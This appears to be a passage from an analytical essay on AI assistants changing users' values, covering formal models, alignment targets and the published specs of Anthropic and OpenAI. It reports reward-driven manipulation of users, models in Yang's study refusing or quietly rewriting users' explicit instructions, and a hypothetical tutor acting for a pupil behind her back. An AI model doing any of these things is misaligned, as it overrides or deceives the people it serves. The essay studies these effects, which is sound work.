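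The effect depends on who influences whom. In simulations with ten groups, people with random contacts ended up in one mixed cluster. People who regularly replaced their contacts with the ten people whose values were closest to their own stayed in separate clusters.

An assistant does reduce diversity if it also follows values chosen by its developer. Suppose those values are at zero, midway between the two communities, and pull on M as strongly as the user's do. With Rosa's α and λ, this alone moves the communities to +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet. The developer's pull also continues after conditions settle, whereas the pull of a purely personal assistant disappears. In a further extension where assistants learn from one another's output, the assistants of two people with no social contact converge.

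An assistant that copies its user's values too slowly delays changes in those values, while one that follows a shared standard makes users' values more alike. Faster updating would help with the delay. To reduce the similarity, a company would have to weaken the shared standard, which may include rules it has good reason to keep.

### A system that gains by changing its user

Nothing in the DeepMind model tries to influence anyone, and the assistant holds people back only because its information about them is out of date. Carroll and colleagues study systems that choose their actions to earn a reward. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of decisions made in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing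 actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

A standard Markov decision process uses one fixed reward function. A *Dynamic Reward* Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, which the system's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which also rates the system's possible actions when the person is in a different state.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energised for the next step, and without one she is tired. Her ratings depend on her state:

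| Who is rating | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | +10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the trainer scores each step by how Diana feels at the time. Over two steps, leaving her alone totals 20 and nudging her totals 0. Over three, leaving her alone totals 30 and nudging her totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, the trainer does better by changing what Diana wants than by giving her what she wants now.

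These are the same numbers as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Correcting Bob's rating of his conversion to far below −100 wouldn't solve this, because a converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and so on without limit. The numbers also mean little unless a rating of 100 from one self is worth the same as a 100 from another, which nobody knows how to check.

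### The eight targets

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate it once he was one. The table shows what an assistant would do under each of the eight targets that Carroll and colleagues compare, if Diana starts out tired and Derek starts out ambitious.

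| Target | Whose ratings count | Nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes, from three steps | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | No | Yes |
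| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the AI may not change how the person develops | No | No |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged | Those of one self chosen as the right judge | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self's, and none may do worse than without the AI | No | No |

Only the constrained target and ParetoUD leave both people alone. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, first rules out any policy that some possible self would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. It permits influence that every self welcomes, but tired Diana can veto every nudge on her own. By the same standard, a teacher could not push a reluctant pupil to read if the pupil rated the lessons below being left alone, even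 if the pupil would be grateful as an adult.

The final-reward target probably matters most in practice. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge replies after reading them. It rewards a system for leaving people satisfied, regardless of how the system does it. A system trained this way would convert Bob even in a single step.

Limiting how far ahead a system looks does not reliably help. Under the real-time target, a short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. But in another example, a recommender system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, because users lose trust in it only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

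Judging a system by a person's initial ratings can also cause lock-in, and more actively than in the DeepMind model. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later changes his mind by chance, the system would score better by changing it back. Asking him for new ratings periodically may not help, since by then he may again say he wants conspiracy theories.

Both ParetoUD and the constrained target compare a system with doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define. It will get harder to define as assistants spread, because researchers can no longer easily observe what people would have become without one. Because of such difficulties, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as governing how preferences develop. Their proposal builds on the same formalism.

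### Counting the same opinion twice

Qiu and colleagues also model mathematically the feedback loop they looked for in ChatGPT records, in which people take an assistant's repetition of their own opinions as independent evidence. The loop can cause lock-in even when the assistant's picture of the user is up to date and the assistant isn't rewarded for influencing the user. In the model, a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each gets new, imperfect evidence at every step. They also consult an assistant that combines everyone's opinions, so they count their own opinions twice.

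Whether the group settles on a false answer depends on the number of people multiplied by the assistant's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the assistant. Trust of 1 means taking a stated opinion to be as reliable as claimed, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the group grows more confident in a false answer, and further evidence cannot correct it. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction puts the product above 1.

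This condition looks easy to meet in large groups, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows. People also check facts, and assistants learn from sources other than their users. The result is also about beliefs rather than values, since the proof assumes there is a true answer that people can miss. Something similar could happen with values if people take an assistant's agreement as a sign that most others share their view. The assistant would then make them more certain without giving them a new reason. Researchers could look for this effect by asking people how sure they are as well as what they think.

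### Whether E is worth following

In the DeepMind model, every set of conditions has a best set of values, and any distance from those values is a loss. That makes sense for some norms. A village that gets cars needs new habits about crossing the road, and people who keep the old ones will get hurt. It makes less sense if E moves because a government starts to persecute a minority. Someone who falls fifty weeks behind would be slower to join the persecution, and this would be a loss in the model.

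Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish helpful from harmful change, and that strong ties to earlier values could protect people from some catastrophes. The formula for Rosa's gap is correct under either interpretation. It gives the length of a delay, but judging whether the delay is bad requires a moral argument from outside the model.

This also affects the remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever a person falls behind. In their simulations, it worked best when the assistant also updated its model of the person faster, since an outdated model would later pull the person back. But the assistant would need to know E, and a company that used popular opinion as a substitute would weaken its users' ties to their values exactly when they disagreed with the majority.

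### Whether assistants pull backwards

M is an average of a person's past values, so in the basic model an assistant can only pull a person towards their past values. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether real assistants do something like this. A simulated executive spent ten rounds talking to each of six models about a past decision to remove an employee called Alex, then asked for a letter that went against the conversation. For example, an executive who had repeatedly defended the removal would ask for a letter offering to reinstate Alex.

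GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Claude mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote every letter, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance.

Some models complied but changed the message. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies conveyed the decision faithfully. In another 36, the email said the company was merely postponing its stock-market listing. GPT-5.4 made that change in 13 of its 15 runs and withheld the email in the other two, so a model that seldom refuses may still hold people to an earlier plan.

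People may not notice the change. Yang had 360 Americans take part in an investment scenario with a scripted assistant. They all decided to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. Sixty got a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still meant to cancel.

These results support the idea that an assistant can hold people to their past, but they concern instructions rather than values. The participants who sent the wrong letter may have wanted the same things as before. Questioning a sudden reversal can also be good advice. Since the models behaved so differently, using a single α for everyone, as most of the DeepMind simulations do, is unrealistic.

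In other experiments, assistants pulled users in directions unrelated to their past. The slanted writing assistants moved people towards the position in the assistants' hidden instructions. This result fits the extension with developer-chosen values better than the basic model. An assistant might also pull people forwards, for instance by telling Rosa how other villages with seasonal workers divide pay.

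### The missing new skill

The most important assumption for a comparison with literacy is that w never changes, so people get no better or worse at learning from experience however long they use their assistants. Literacy may have had its largest effects by changing this ability, since people who can read can learn from far more than their own lives.

Suppose Rosa's assistant still pulls her backwards with α = 0.2 but also teaches her to compare records and ask better questions, so that w rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the formula, her gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the same as it was without an assistant. If she instead stops paying attention because the assistant handles her accounts, and w falls to 0.05, the gap doubles from 0.5 to 1. The model's pessimistic result for strong influence could therefore disappear or get much worse, depending on how the assistant changes w, which the model leaves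 out.

Other models let skills change, but mostly for the worse. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone raises their unaided skill towards its maximum, and using AI lowers it towards a minimum.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) adds a feedback loop. In this model, people learn from their mistakes when they practise, lose skill when they delegate, and delegate more when AI seems to do better than they do. This leads to two stable outcomes, one with high skill and one with low skill, and a small difference in someone's initial skill or reliance can decide which one they reach. A more capable AI can make the low-skill outcome more likely, because delegating looks worthwhile for longer.

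That pattern resembles what happened to the Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot and then did worse in the exam. But neither model includes a tool that builds skill through use, as an abacus does and as the physics tutor at Harvard did. A model of the arrival of writing based on the same assumptions would include Thamus's worry about memory but leave out what people gained by reading.

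An experiment could find out which way w moves. Researchers could randomly give people either an assistant that provides answers or one that makes them work through the problem, then follow them through a change that calls for new priorities, such as becoming a parent or managing former colleagues. They would then remove both assistants and measure how quickly each group adjusted to a second change. If the people who had worked through problems adjusted faster, a model with a fixed w could not represent what they had learned.

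## What an AI system should be aligned to if it changes its users

Developers have to choose an alignment target before anyone knows whether assistants make people better or worse at revising their values. An invented case helps to compare the possible targets. Nekesa is a fourteen-year-old girl from the district where the Kenyan scholarship trial took place. She believes that people should respect leaders rather than question them, and that a man may beat a wife who misbehaves. Her school is about to give her an AI tutor for mathematics and English. In the trial, better and longer schooling made young women less accepting of authority and domestic violence. The developer has good reason to expect the tutor to change Nekesa in the same way, although its lessons never mention leaders or husbands.

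Suppose the company could also supply a strict tutor, which teaches mathematics and English as well as the ordinary one but praises pupils for doing as they are told. Nekesa would become more deferential. Many people who would accept the ordinary tutor would object to the strict one, so a good alignment target should account for the difference.

### Her values on one date

The simplest target is a record of what Nekesa valued on a particular day, such as the day before her first lesson. Its main advantage is that the tutor can't make its job easier by changing what she wants, because the record stays the same. People sometimes choose this kind of protection for themselves. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any orders he gave while he could hear the Sirens. Someone who has given up gambling might ask an assistant to hold them to that decision.

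But every step away from deference is a loss by the standard of Nekesa's values at fourteen. A tutor aligned to those values would teach her fractions and then try to restore her respect for authority, so it would end up much like the strict tutor. If she still had the assistant at twenty and refused a husband her father had chosen, it would take her father's side because of what she believed at fourteen. Choosing a later date doesn't help, because if the company had given her the strict tutor and recorded her values at twenty, the record would preserve whatever that tutor had done to her.

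### Her values as they are now

An assistant could instead keep track of Nekesa's values as they change and serve the ones she holds now. People who change their minds don't have to keep acting on their old opinions, and neither does anyone who works for them. For example, a lawyer whose client decides to settle should stop preparing for trial. With this target, the developer also doesn't have to decide which of Nekesa's values are better, and she avoids most of the delay that an outdated assistant would cause.

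But both tutors satisfy this target equally well. The ordinary tutor would fit the girl when she is deferential in January and when she is more questioning in December. The strict tutor would also fit her in both months. The target only compares the tutor with the pupil at each moment, so it gives no reason to object to how she changed. If the developer also rewarded the tutor for satisfying her, the tutor would have an incentive to make her easier to satisfy, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

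### The values she would hold after reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should look past what people want now and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to mistakes of every kind.

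He was writing about humanity as a whole and a system far more powerful than a tutor. "Coherent" means that the system would act where people's improved wishes agree. The best argument for the proposal is that it allows for moral progress. If Americans in 1800 had built a machine to serve the values most of them held, it might have protected slavery indefinitely. People today probably have moral blind spots too, and a target based on reflection leaves room to correct them.

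In Nekesa's case, the AI system would be aligned to what she would think about authority if she had the relevant facts and time to consider them without pressure. She might well decide that husbands have no right to beat their wives. But a fourteen-year-old would need an education to learn enough about law, history and other people's lives to reflect properly. The imagined Nekesa would therefore already have had something like the lessons, so her approval of them would do little to justify them.

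The developer could try to avoid this by giving her more time to think without changing how she reasons. But the villager who would not discuss white bears with Luria might still have refused after a hundred more years of thinking. Similarly, if Nekesa treats her father's word as a good enough reason, she may reflect for a long time and then do as he says. Schooling can change reasoning norms, so what she concludes depends on whether she reflects before or after the lessons.

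This target leads to the worst results when a system acts on its prediction of what a wiser user would want. Suppose the tutor concludes that a wiser Nekesa would leave home. It could apply to boarding schools in her name and hide her father's messages, even though Nekesa wants to stay. Yudkowsky recognised dangers of this kind, and discussed how uncertain a prediction might be and how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. A cautious system would hold back when the prediction was very uncertain or the wish was very hard to explain, which could be most of the time for a girl whose education has barely begun.

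### A weighting of past, present and future selves

Perhaps an AI system should be aligned to more than one version of Nekesa. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values will change should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution, and Tomašev and colleagues cite it as an argument against freezing anyone's preferences. The proposal has some support in ordinary life. People save for their future retired selves, and some finish a project partly because their younger selves gave years to it.

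Suppose Nekesa would rate three possible lives from 0 to 100 as follows, at fourteen and again at thirty. Each rating at thirty comes from the woman she would be if she had lived that life.

| Life | Rating at fourteen | Rating at thirty |
|---|---|---|
| With the ordinary tutor | 30 | 90 |
| Without a tutor | 60 | 70 |
| With the strict tutor | 65 | 95 |

If both ages get equal weight, life with the ordinary tutor scores 60 and life without a tutor scores 65, so Nekesa should not have the ordinary lessons. If the fourteen-year-old gets only a quarter of the weight, the scores become 75 and 67.5, and she should. The lessons score higher whenever the fourteen-year-old's weight is below 0.4. Pettigrew wrote about people making decisions for themselves, but if an assistant used his method, someone at the company would have to choose the weights, and that choice could settle whether girls like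 Nekesa got an education.

The bottom row shows a worse problem. Nekesa prefers the strict tutor to the ordinary one at both ages, because she starts out deferential and later becomes content to defer. The strict tutor therefore scores higher whatever weight each age gets. A weighted average can resolve disagreements between her earlier and later selves, but it doesn't protect her from a system that produces a later self who is pleased with the result.

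### The woman she would have become anyway

Another candidate is the set of values Nekesa would have developed without the system. Courts similarly award damages by asking what would have happened if the defendant had not acted. This standard allows for changes that come from growing older, making friends or suffering losses, and rules out only those the system causes. It also lets a developer limit the system's influence without claiming to know which values are best.

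For Nekesa, though, life without the tutor may mean a school where teachers hit pupils, and quite possibly no secondary school at all. Both tutors fail this standard, because the ordinary one makes her less deferential than she would have been without it and the strict one makes her more deferential. If the ordinary tutor couldn't teach English without making her less deferential, it could meet the standard by praising obedience just enough to cancel the effect.

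The target is also hard to apply, because no study can show how Nekesa in particular would have turned out without the tutor. If this company didn't supply its tutor, the school might buy a similar one from a competitor. Nekesa would then change anyway, so each company could excuse its own influence by pointing to the other.

### Limits on the process of change

Kanwal and Tran take a different approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people form their preferences partly by interacting with other people, institutions and tools, so a widely used system will inevitably influence those preferences. They conclude that developers should set limits on how it does so.

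They describe preferences as having four layers. Nekesa may have a short-term want to stop work for the day. Passing the exam is a goal. Being a good daughter is part of her identity, a longer commitment to being a certain kind of person. Respect and security are values, the most general layer. An assistant that looks only at what she clicks on will learn mostly about her short-term wants.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what a system chooses to do from how its designers set up the interaction. The tutor might choose the next problem, while the designers decide whether it gives hints or answers. This distinction makes it easier to tell which changes come from the system's learned behaviour and which come from product decisions people made.

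The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but five criteria limit how it may do so.

| Criterion | What it requires | How it applies to Nekesa |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between her layers stays below a set amount | Counts against the lessons if she comes to value independence but still wants to be an obedient daughter |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she does not think a readily available alternative would have been better | Both tutors might pass |
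| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to those she would have under a chosen baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow | The ordinary tutor passes if it teaches accurately |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the system is unsure what she wants, it preserves or widens her options | Favours the ordinary tutor |

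This proposal distinguishes the two tutors best. If the strict tutor makes Nekesa less able to consider a life her father hasn't chosen, it does badly on empowerment, even if she is content. It would also break the rule on factual errors if it led her to believe that all women live like the women in her village.

*Reflective endorsement* normally means that a person approves of a change in their own values after informed and unpressured thought. But Kanwal and Tran's formula measures only whether the changed person is dissatisfied with what happened, so a system could pass by producing someone who is easily satisfied. The other criteria have to prevent this.

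Suppose a questionnaire measures Nekesa's deference from 0 to 100 each month. The limit on influence caps the monthly gap between her expected score with the tutor and her expected score under the baseline, and it also caps the sum of these gaps over time. If the tutor leaves her 2 points less deferential than she would be under the baseline, and this lasts, the sum grows by 24 points a year and reaches 240 after ten years, even if she stopped using the tutor after the first year. A lasting benefit such as literacy would therefore exceed any fixed cap on the sum if the developer counted for long enough.

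The formula also compares averages, so a tutor with an equal chance of making Nekesa 20 points more or less deferential would comply, because her expected score would not change. A developer could fix this by comparing the full range of possible results, and fix the problem with the budget by counting only new changes. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point, so these faults don't defeat the general idea.

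The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. But if the tutors available in Busia demand obedience, that baseline would count against the ordinary tutor. They also admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Nekesa's view of wife-beating is such a case. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers must also make moral judgements about which changes are improvements.

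Inner coherence gives the least acceptable answer. A girl has no inner conflict if her wants, goals, identity and values all favour obedience, but she may have a lot once she starts to question her father. A strict limit on conflict would therefore favour keeping Nekesa as she is. The limit has to be loose enough to allow the conflict that often comes with growing up, and the mathematics doesn't show how loose that is.

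### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these documents address influence mostly by limiting how the models may influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society.

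The constitution uses reflection for a narrower purpose than Yudkowsky did. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. A developer can check this fairly easily by asking the person, whereas nobody can ask an imaginary Nekesa with years more education what she wants.

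OpenAI's approach has changed. In 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default. In a later announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asked models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

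The 2024 rule was only that models should not try to change people's minds. Under the new value, models should make people more capable, which already changes them and may change their values too.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which a model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest reasons they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, the tutor could ask Nekesa whether she had thought about boarding school, but it could not apply for her based on its own prediction. This rules out the most alarming implication of the reflective target.

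Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and that a model can learn little from them about difficult cases. Nekesa's case is difficult because, under the Model Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms. If daughters in her village are expected to defer to their fathers, following that norm may conflict with strengthening her ability to choose.

A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and the company's study of conversations found Claude giving one-sided verdicts on users' partners.

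Even a model that followed these rules perfectly could change Nekesa's views. The constitution lets organisations that build on Claude restrict what it discusses, so her school could forbid any mention of politics or marriage, and a lesson on fractions involves no deception or manipulation. But if learning mathematics and English makes girls less deferential, rules about how an assistant persuades people will not prevent the change, because it does not come from persuasion.

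### The case for anticipating drift

Since rules about persuasion miss such effects, developers could try to predict how a system will change its users and design it accordingly. They are much better placed to do this than anyone was with writing. A company can give two versions of an assistant to different schools and change one of them the following month, whereas nobody could give an alphabet to half the villages in a region, compare their values ten years later and correct it.

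The two chatbots in the Turkish mathematics trial had different effects on skill, which shows how much design can matter. A developer could test for effects on values in the same way. If the strict tutor's praise makes girls more deferential, removing the praise would be easy. A developer that found such an effect would have a duty to act even if it had not intended it, just as a drug company would if it learned that its pills had a serious side effect.

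Refusing to predict does not make the company neutral either, because somebody still has to decide what the tutor praises. If the company leaves that to user ratings, the tutor will give whatever praise pupils like to hear. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A tutor that remembers a girl for ten years would then need far more attention than a spelling checker.

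### Bad predictions and deliberate steering

Predictions about thinking tools have often been wrong. Thamus expected writing to produce false wisdom, yet readers later built sciences that depend on written records. The Kenyan trial's results went against the theory that schools train people to obey. A charity in 2001 that accepted this theory and cared about girls' independence might have decided not to help them stay in school.

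But it took a trial to show that the theory was wrong there, so the record supports measuring effects more than it supports ignoring them. It is also much easier to predict next year's answers from a randomised comparison of two tutors than to predict how an alphabet will change a civilisation. The objection still has force for effects that take a generation to appear, because no company can wait that long for results. When such effects are possible, developers should keep the design easy to reverse rather than rely on a forecast.

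A more serious objection is that forecasting values makes it easier to steer them. A company that knows how to avoid making girls deferential could use the same knowledge to make them so, and a government might pay it to. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If the tutor predicts that Nekesa will be questioning authority by sixteen and chooses her reading to fit that prediction, the reading may help cause the change.

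The best reply is that companies already compare versions of their assistants and keep the ones that perform well on measures such as user ratings. This can change users' values without anybody looking for the effect. Refusing to measure values would therefore let some of the steering continue and make it harder to detect. A company could reduce the danger by letting outside researchers do the measuring and by publishing their findings. Publication would also show a government which version to order, but if the findings stayed secret, only the company would know them.

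### When the people who changed approve

Suppose the outside researchers ask people whether they mind how they have changed. Most people may say no, for a reason that the philosopher L. A. Paul examines in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her argument starts from the usual way of making a big decision, in which people imagine how each option would turn out and judge the results by what they care about. Some experiences make this impossible:

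1. People cannot know what certain experiences are like until they have them. Nobody learns the taste of a durian from a description.
2. Some experiences also change what people care about most. Having a child may do both.
3. Before such an experience, people cannot imagine the outcome well enough to judge it.
4. They also have no obvious reason to judge it by their present values instead of the values they will have afterwards.

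Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. All their friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that they would never go back. This testimony is hard to use because becoming a vampire might make anyone feel that way.

Literacy raises a similar problem. Almost everyone who has published a judgement of writing, including Plato, could read, and reading may have helped form their standards. People who grow up with AI assistants may approve of whatever those assistants did to their values, just as Nekesa at thirty might approve of either tutor. Tomašev and colleagues use Paul's work to argue against freezing values, since holding people to their present values could keep them from experiences that change what they value. But the same work makes it hard to rely on people's approval once they have changed.

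One reply is that people do not always approve afterwards. Some people who join a religious group later leave it, and some of Claude's users regretted sending messages it had drafted. Researchers can therefore learn something from approval, especially when people could easily go back and have recently lived without the tool. An adult who learned to read last year can judge the change better than someone who learned at six, although even that adult now looks back as a reader.

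Another reply is that approval does not settle the matter. In a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager who has a baby. The girl will love the child and be glad she had it, but it may still have been better to wait. If being glad afterwards does not make a choice right, people have to judge the change itself. Sometimes they can do so without asking whether the person is a better judge before or after the change. A beating injures Nekesa whether or not she thinks her husband has a right to give it. This approach works less well when the change is to people's respect for elders, because much of what is at stake is what people care about.

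Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that people usually acquire values in a single leap. Someone who takes a music class may start with only a vague sense of why the music is worth hearing and gradually learn to value it. Nekesa could try a month of lessons and then decide whether to go on. The trial month protects her only if the early lessons leave her able to judge the later ones. A trial would not have protected Bob in this way, because his first exposure to conspiracy theories was enough to reverse his opinion of further exposure.

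Paul answers that people can choose a transformative experience in order to discover who they will become. An adult who knew that an assistant was likely to change them could accept it for that reason. The company cannot make that choice for the adult, and Nekesa is too young to make it alone.

In work from the early 1990s, the philosopher John Christman suggested a more practical test: whether people would resist a change if they paid attention to how it came about. Nekesa would probably not mind hearing that girls who learn mathematics and English tend to become less deferential, but she might well mind hearing that the school had asked for quieter pupils and the company had adjusted the praise. The test is not conclusive, since a very deferential woman might approve of that too. Still, if people object to a change once they learn how it happened, a developer has a strong reason to stop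 causing it.

Together these replies support a limited kind of anticipation. Developers should measure the effects they can, tell people about them and leave out features whose main effect is to make users easier to manage. They should not choose a future set of values and move people towards it. This approach still favours people's ability to judge for themselves, so a family that prizes obedience could reasonably say the developer has taken a side.

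Telling people what the ordinary tutor is likely to do also has a drawback, because Nekesa's father may then refuse to let her use it. Hiding the effect would avoid his refusal, but the company would then be deciding in secret how other people's daughters turn out. Many governments have faced the same conflict over schooling and made school compulsory, but they did so through laws that parents could at least read and oppose.
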